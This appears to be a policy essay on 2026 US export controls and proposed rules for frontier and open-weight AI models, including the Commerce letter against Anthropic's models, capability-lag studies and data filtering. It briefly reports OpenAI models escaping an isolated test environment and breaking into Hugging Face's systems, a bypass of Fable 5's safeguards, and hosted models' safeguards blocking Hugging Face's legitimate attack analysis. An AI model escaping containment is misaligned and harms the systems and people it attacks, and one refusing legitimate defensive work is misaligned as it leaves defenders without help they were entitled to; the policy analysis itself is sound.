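American companies already need the government's permission to send certain software and technical information abroad. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to stop foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and had not sent them to anyone. The company switched off both models worldwide, and the department withdrew its order 18 days later.

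### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter has to check whether the regulations cover an item and whether it matches an entry on a control list. Each entry gives reasons for the control, which determine the countries to which exports need a license. BIS can also require a license for an unlisted item based on who will receive it or how they will use it. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The rule is artifact-based because prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the item to cause harm.

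Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A chip maker that shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas needs the same license it would need to mail them to Shanghai, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. The rule does not cover object code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

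The regulations mostly exempt published material. If anyone can obtain a program or technical document and pass it on freely, as with a file on a public website, no license is necessary. The exemption covers scientific journals, open-source software and open weights.

BIS usually changes the control list by issuing a public rule, which takes months. It can act much faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

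### Item 4E091

The United States first added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also created item 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in California's SB 1047. A developer would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries.

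The rule exempted weights that the developer had published. A developer would therefore have needed a license to send its weights to a bank in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download. This distinction makes little sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from foreign adversaries. It makes more sense if the aim is to protect a trade secret, since publication ends the secret anyway. The exemption made little difference at the time, because Meta's largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train, well under half the threshold.

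Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, so no developer needed a license under item 4E091. When the department wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had no list entry for weights and had to find another legal basis.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic had warned about the hacking ability of its model Mythos and kept it from wide release. On June 9, 2026, it released Fable 5, a public version with cybersecurity safeguards. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

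Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

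The letter did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. An IP address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship, and the letter covered a Canadian in Ohio as well as one in Toronto. Many people also reach a hosted model through another company's software, so Anthropic would also have needed those companies to check their users. It had no system for these checks, and within hours it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

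The two sides disagreed about how much risk Fable 5 added beyond that of other public models, which only technical evidence could settle. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown how to get past the model's safeguards. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

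Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). This lets BIS act quickly, but it also removes a check on a department that may be acting for the wrong reasons. Suspicion was natural here because the administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

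On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards, so for a few days organizations that defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos while Fable remained unavailable. This resembles the American rules on biological agents, which let registered holders possess agents that other people may not.

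The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

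The conditions are all duties of care that have little to do with exports and apply equally when the person misusing the model is American. The department had used its power over an artifact to get promises about conduct. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be partly why the department withdrew the letter, but it may also have done so because it had obtained the promises it wanted.

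### Whether using a hosted model exports anything

Rozenshtein points out that an export control could apply to a model's weights, to dangerous outputs, or to any use of the running model, and the legal case is different for each.

The case for export controls is strongest for weights, because giving them to a foreign engineer is much like giving that engineer a controlled design. But a control on weights alone would not have affected customers, who never receive them. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

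The letter went further and treated access itself as an export, although customers see only the model's answers. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

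Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover it. This is fairly weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bureau's opinions matter more, since cloud companies had relied on them for years.

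The government's best reply may be distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had complained that Chinese laboratories did this to its models. If a foreign competitor can copy much of a model's ability this way, access may be almost as good as having the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This does not fully answer the government's point. Sending controlled object code out of the country can still be an export, although a user in Toronto doesn't receive the model's object code either.

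Distillation also doesn't explain why the order covered everyone. Copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, far more than a Canadian accountant makes by asking Fable a few questions a day. A rule against bulk use, or against use by known competitors, would address distillation.

Rozenshtein raises a different argument, that some outputs may themselves be controlled technology, which fits the government's stated fears better. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a hosted model writes working attack code for a user in Moscow, the company that runs it has plausibly exported technology. But most outputs do not meet the definition, so a ban on all foreign use would have to rest on the claim that the model's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed. The outputs also did not exist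 when Lutnick wrote the letter. Judges would face the same difficulty in applying British terrorism law or the Atomic Energy Act to instructions that a model has not yet produced.

The first of the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a set of named countries, so it does not obviously justify requiring licenses for Germans or Canadians. The second lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That provision is broad, but the department had never used it before, and the letter did not identify which controlled items the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

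The department could probably control weights and might be able to control particular outputs, but it stretched the law to cover all access. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, made a similar argument in a lawsuit on June 23, a week before the controls ended. Economic sanctions would have been no easier to use, because the statute behind them protects "informational materials" from the President's control, and a language model's outputs arguably qualify.

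The digital rights group EFF, which helped bring the encryption cases of the 1990s, objects that the government singled out one company. Other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary testing program. This difference in treatment is a strong argument for a rule that applies to every developer whose model passes the same tests, though it does not show that Fable was safe.

The order was legally weak, but it worked quickly because one company controlled every copy of both models. BIS has since found a firmer way to regulate remote access. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under this rule,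 BIS does not have to call remote access an export, because it already controls the chips and limits what their owners may do with them.

### Open weights and the exemption for published files

The June letter would have been useless against an open-weight model, because a developer cannot cut off access to weights it has already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint because they are physical objects from a few suppliers, and a laboratory needs thousands of them to train a leading model. The developer's decision to publish the weights is another chokepoint.

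At present, publishing weights takes them outside the regulations. BIS could change that, because the exemption already has exceptions. BIS still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled certain files posted online that a machine can use directly to make the main part of a gun. A similar exception could treat publishing weights as an export if they fail a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would then need a license, and the government would have to defend the rule against the First Amendment arguments people have made about code.

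An essay in Just Security opposes export controls on open models. It argues that attempts to keep public information from particular people would often fail and might damage American innovation and influence. It recommends assessing the risk of each model and choosing a suitable form of release. The objection is convincing against a rule that lets everyone except Chinese users download a public file, but not against controlling the decision to publish, which is close to what the essay recommends.

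Controls on American weights alone would gain limited time. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the most capable hosted ones. The open models the institute tested were Chinese. If Chinese developers keep publishing weights, a ban on an American model may delay the spread of a capability by a few months, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair vulnerable software.

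### Proposals against Chinese models

Export controls restrict what leaves the country, so they cannot stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban imports of AI technology developed or produced in China, as well as exports of American AI technology to China. Congress has not passed the bill. Its bans would begin 180 days after it became law, and violators would face the penalties set out in export control law. Someone who downloaded the weights of a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek could therefore face prison, although the bill does not specifically mention downloads.

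*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what form a ban on open weights could take, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Who a ban affects depends on which act it forbids. A ban on publishing applies to developers, and a ban on hosting applies to websites and cloud companies. A ban on importing, like Hawley's, could apply to any student who downloads the weights to a laptop. A law could also apply only to government agencies, forbidding them to buy products that contain the weights.

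A ban based on origin also has to define what counts as a Chinese model. The city government of Rio de Janeiro has published a model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Lawfare. American companies also fine-tune Chinese models. A drafter would have to decide how much further training, if any, makes such a model no longer Chinese. The British offense on CSAM generators raises a similar problem with merged files, but courts applying it can at least consider what the file was made to do.

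A model's country of origin is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. Hawley's bill would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous model from France. If the aim is safety, the government would do better to base the law on tests of what a model can do. The bill's opponents could also rely on *Lamont*, in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

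The Trump administration has threatened other measures. In July 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that possible responses included sanctions and the Entity List, a register of organizations subject to special export restrictions. An Entity List designation would limit what Americans may send to Moonshot, but would not by itself prevent anyone from downloading its weights. Uren doubts that distillation fully explains the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, and reports that Beijing may itself restrict exports of open weights. Such a restriction could reduce the supply of open weights more than any American import ban, because it would apply before publication.

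Supporters of a ban have a better version in a Tech Policy Press essay, which proposes outlawing any open model that fails the government's safety review. The essay answers the objection that only outlaws would then have the model by noting that most people need a website such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them. American law can reach both. This ban would be based on a model's danger instead of its nationality, and would mainly burden companies that can afford lawyers.

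Opponents of restrictions emphasize what people would lose. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress in December 2026 to preserve access to open weights, citing lower AI costs and other benefits across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Brookings warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares such a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices.

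*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, connects the issue to national independence, or "AI sovereignty". In the June episode, a European hospital that relied on Fable lost access overnight because of a letter about someone else's security, whereas a hospital running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders.

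Another argument against bans is that defenders may need the banned models. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A ban on Chinese weights would have denied it that model, although giving verified defenders wider access to hosted models would have solved the same problem.

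These objections are strong against a ban on all open or all Chinese models. They are much weaker against a ban on the few models that fail a serious test, since most businesses would still have cheap alternatives. Some supposed opponents nearly agree on this. After more than 230 companies and organizations signed a letter defending open weights, critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, as *Responsibility follows control* recounts. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

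### Approval before release

A general licensing law would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model to anyone, at home or abroad. Like an export control, it is artifact-based, since it applies even if the model turns out to be harmless. Senator Adam Schiff proposed such a law, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee independent organizations' tests of advanced models, and a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

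Two other proposals would also create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards for models. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent testers and set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three proposals would override stricter state laws.

Hashim and his colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration's system is officially voluntary. In his executive order of June 2, 2026, the President invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that the order authorizes no mandatory license. But on June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's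 request. It got permission for a broad launch in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objects that officials finalized the program's details in August without publishing them. With secret criteria, the government could favor a friendly company or give only one political party early access to a model. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review. In August, a group of senators asked the administration which laws it relied on and which officials make the decisions, according to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). A statute would settle both questions, and it could include the procedural safeguards that Vagle recommends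 for licenses on weights.

Here is where the main measures stood on December 5, 2026.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Item 4E091 | Exports of unpublished weights above 10^26 calculations | Withdrawn in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| Letter to Anthropic | Foreigners' access to two hosted models | Withdrawn on June 30, 2026; the department may reimpose it |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing directly; it invites developers to submit models for testing | In effect, officially voluntary |
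| Chip rule of November 2026 | Data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreigners' remote use of controlled technology | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| Hawley's bill | Imports of AI technology from China and exports to it | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Use or release of models that fail government standards | Discussion draft |

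The case for requiring approval in advance is stronger for open weights than for hosted models. If a hosted model proves dangerous, the government could order the company to turn it off. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July 2026 House bill that would allow such orders. The company can comply within hours, as Anthropic did, so the public loses relatively little if regulators wait for evidence. A shutdown order does not work for open weights, because others keep their copies. A statute could therefore require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, while requiring only testing for hosted models and letting the government suspend them.

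For open weights, the tests would have to cover versions without safeguards, and the law would have to say when a modified model needs new approval. Requiring approval for every adapter would overwhelm the regulator. But if modified models never needed new approval, a developer could get a mild version approved and later publish the dangerous part as an add-on.

A law that applied only at release would also come too late for some hazards. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released, so such a law would not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before release. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

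## What controlling a model file can achieve once copies exist

Banning possession of a model, or requiring developers to get approval before publishing one, is worthwhile only if the model makes serious harm more likely and controlling the file reduces that risk. The first condition fails if the model adds little to what people can find in a library, and the second fails if anyone who wants a copy can still get one.

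The number of crimes a ban prevents depends on how many would-be offenders it keeps from the model, multiplied by how much the model raises their chance of success. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some crime, and 1% succeed without a certain model and 3% with it. If all of them use the model, it adds 20 successful crimes a year. A ban that keeps the model from 100 of them prevents two of those crimes, while a ban that keeps it from 900 prevents 18. Knowing how capable the model is therefore isn't enough to estimate how many crimes a ban would prevent.

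### Marginal risk

Marginal risk became a common term in 2024, when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. Consider how well existing defenses deal with it.
4. Measure how much an open model adds.
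5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not established what open models added. For example, showing that a model can write a convincing phishing email is not enough if a criminal with moderate writing skills could already write one.

The NTIA report of July 2024 took a similar approach. It compared open weights with hosted models and with older technologies, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and advised the government to keep monitoring. That conclusion was reasonable for the models available then, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

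Marginal risk is also hard to measure when developers release new models every few weeks. Each open model changes what people can already do, so an assessor who compares it only with the previous one may find a small difference every time, even if the total over two years is large. A second comparison, with what people could do on a fixed earlier date, would show the total. That total would help a government decide how much to spend on defenses, but it would not justify banning the latest model, because the earlier ones would remain available.

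### Help for novices in biology

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers gave 153 novices tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. One group could use leading AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that using a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered novices slightly or helped them a lot.

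Models seem to help much more with written plans and computer-based problems. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems they could solve at a computer. These results are compatible with the laboratory trial if the hardest part is handling cells and equipment. However, all three studies used models that are now old, and newer ones can presumably guide a beginner better.

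None of these trials measured what publishing the weights adds. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and compared the result with other models. The retrained model was less capable than OpenAI's hosted model o3, and at most slightly better at biology than open models already available for download. This is the right comparison for a rule about weights because it accounts for how others could modify the model.

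Some open models also refuse less to begin with. The US standards agency NIST found that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyze the attack on its systems, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. This finding concerns the model's safeguards and doesn't yet show how much risk the model adds, because a refusal prevents little if the answer is easy to find elsewhere.

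### Help for attackers

The evidence on hacking is stronger, partly because researchers can test a model directly instead of recruiting novices and waiting for lab results. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better at both.

The research group Epoch AI checked this against the public evidence in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of them on writing exploits, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. British government testers reached a similar view in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos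 Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

The gain in finding weaknesses is harder to establish. Serious flaws recorded across 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of them with the same funding. For the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited networking software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

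Mythos is a hosted model, so the case for a rule on open weights depends more on what downloadable models can do. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That lead means little, because Epoch AI suspects that leading models have nearly reached the test's maximum score. On a harder test of writing exploits, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models.

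*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical demonstration. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious website to lose files. Researchers ran the test, so it does not establish what a novice could do, but it suggests that software companies have much less time than before to deliver an update.

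People disagree about whether these abilities have caused much additional harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as open weights in April, because little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous. Lambert still expects faster growth in attacks rather than a new kind of disaster, since an exploit is only one step in a crime.

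A single month with few attacks or many disclosed flaws proves little, because criminals need time to adopt a tool and defenders often find the flaws that are disclosed. There is currently good evidence that open models add to attackers' abilities, but much weaker evidence of how much harm has followed.

### Why files are harder to control than guns

Seizing a rifle leaves one fewer in circulation, and replacing it costs money, but when the police seize a laptop with a model on it, everyone else who has the model can still copy it for almost nothing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's latest model as "3T-class", which means roughly three trillion weights. If each weight takes up half a byte, the file is about 1.5 terabytes, and a gigabit home connection can download it in a little over three hours. An adapter, a small file that modifies a model, takes seconds.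 A person also needs to download a model only once, whereas drug dealing involves repeated sales that create witnesses and informants.

Hosting websites can find and remove known abuse images using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when somebody crops or compresses a picture. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026; NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery) reports that no equivalent exists for models. Ordinary digital fingerprints match only exact copies, and altering a file takes minutes. Researchers have therefore tried to build fingerprints that survive alteration, for instance by recording how a model responds to chosen inputs. Others have shown that many of these are easy to defeat, and the newer methods are still at an early stage.

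A website could instead try to work out what a model is for. Since generating a sample could be a crime, Mai and colleagues describe a safer method for adapters, in which the tester feeds random noise through the model, records its internal activity and classifies the adapter from that, without producing a picture. This method can identify a type of adapter, such as one specialized for CSAM, but it cannot yet determine whether an adapter depicts the particular woman who has asked for its removal.

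Some offenders may have no specialized file. A person can combine a general image-editing program with an adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a classmate. Neither is an abuse generator by itself, but together they can produce the same images as one. A law on files would have to cover the combination, which exists only while somebody is using it.

A suspect's computer gives investigators more evidence, such as typed requests and file names. Some developers also put a watermark, an often invisible signal, in every image their model produces. A watermark can help investigators distinguish a person who made an image from one who downloaded it. That distinction could matter a great deal in the United States if more courts follow *Anderegg*. But studies have produced conflicting results on whether fine-tuning removes watermarks.

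It is harder to prove what went into a model. Researchers can test whether a developer trained a model on a particular picture, but Mai and colleagues say the tests do not consistently keep false positives low enough for a court. The tests work better on small adapters trained on few pictures, and many abusive adapters are of that kind. When the paper appeared in November 2026, no one had been prosecuted for generator offenses in England and Wales or the United States.

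Unless they have seized a computer, the authorities depend on public information such as download counts, sample pictures and a model's stated origin. Users supply much of this information and can falsify it, and it disappears when they move to private forums.

Removing files from popular websites mainly stops casual users, but those users may cause much of the harm. A study of fake nudes on the forum 4chan, cited by Mai and colleagues, found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, up from 4.7% in earlier research. Many people who make fake nudes of their acquaintances would probably give up if the tool were inconvenient to find.

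### How much time a control can buy

A rule that cannot stop a capability from spreading may still delay the spread. The possible delay is usually measured by the time between a hosted model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the open-weight lag from an index of general ability. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available hosted model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no open model had passed it, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

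Other methods give longer estimates of the lag. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index and averaged over several months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a longer lag on those with secret questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions.

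Two studies estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated network attacks. One simulation has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and has no defenders. The best open model at the time was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on that simulation. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later applied Epoch AI's hacking index to GLM-5.3.

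| Source | Ability | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Best overall (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Best American (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best available, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | Several, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
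| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | Several, on secret tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures measure how long a capability stays behind a company's safeguards if the company keeps its weights private, not how long a ban on publishing would delay its spread. Raschka's numbers suggest that an American ban on publishing weights would now hardly delay the spread of general capabilities, because the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. If China also stopped publication, the delay would last until another publisher caught up. So the delay depends mostly on what the second-best publisher does, and a government usually does not control that publisher.

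The value of a delay depends on the threat. A software company can repair many flaws in six months, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine takes much longer. For fake intimate images there is nothing to repair, so a delay only postpones the abuse, though that still spares some people.

Falling prices widen access further. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of getting 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

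All of these prices are for using a model, not training one. Training a leading model is still very expensive, so governments still have few developers to regulate, even though those developers have a growing number of customers.

### Changing the model before release

A developer cannot recall its weights, so the best time to reduce the danger is before anyone else has them. The mildest measure is to delay release. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and let selected security companies use the model in the meantime. The early access probably helped more than the safeguards, because users can remove safeguards from open weights, but two weeks is a short time to repair the software that a model can attack.

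A developer can also try to keep the dangerous ability from developing. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, and filtering removed about a sixth of the increase.

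Government tests also point to a large increase. In July, British and American testers examined Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In December, the filtered successor performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No open model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest simulation.

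Filtering probably has so little effect here because hacking relies largely on ordinary programming skills. A model that can find bugs in order to fix them has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and Moonshot was trying to make the model better at programming.

Biology looks more promising, because some dangerous knowledge appears in a fairly small and separate body of writing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without documents related to biological threats. Filtering out those documents left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and about the same performance on everything else. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text did not restore the knowledge. This is a great improvement on training a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place.

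Filtering has limits even in biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, so someone with the relevant papers could ask a model to explain them. The models in the experiment were also very small by present standards, and a larger one might work out some of the omitted information. Even so, filtering is the most useful thing a regulator could require before approving a model for publication, provided that the regulator tests how the model performs after further training instead of accepting a description of the data.

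### Displacement and control through chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights moves the danger to where governments can see less of it. If people cannot get a model lawfully, some will use unauthorized copies, and others will turn to providers in countries with weaker rules. It also argues that countries without the means to train their own models will become more dependent on a few foreign companies.

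People have ordinary reasons to resist a restriction on model files. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied a large online forum for people who run models at home. Members valued privacy, control and a model that no company could change or withdraw, and some wanted to avoid what they saw as censorship. Many would presumably keep their files despite a restriction.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than the argument suggests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a survey in which 69% of organizations had found or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people break workplace rules to use convenient websites, but it doesn't show that they would risk prison for a model file. Displacement would also have to be nearly complete to make a ban pointless. If half the people who would misuse a model never find another copy, the ban has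 halved the marginal harm, even if the other half are harder to monitor.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic there replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The critic seems right about hospitals, which is a reason to give their software suppliers early access to the best models.

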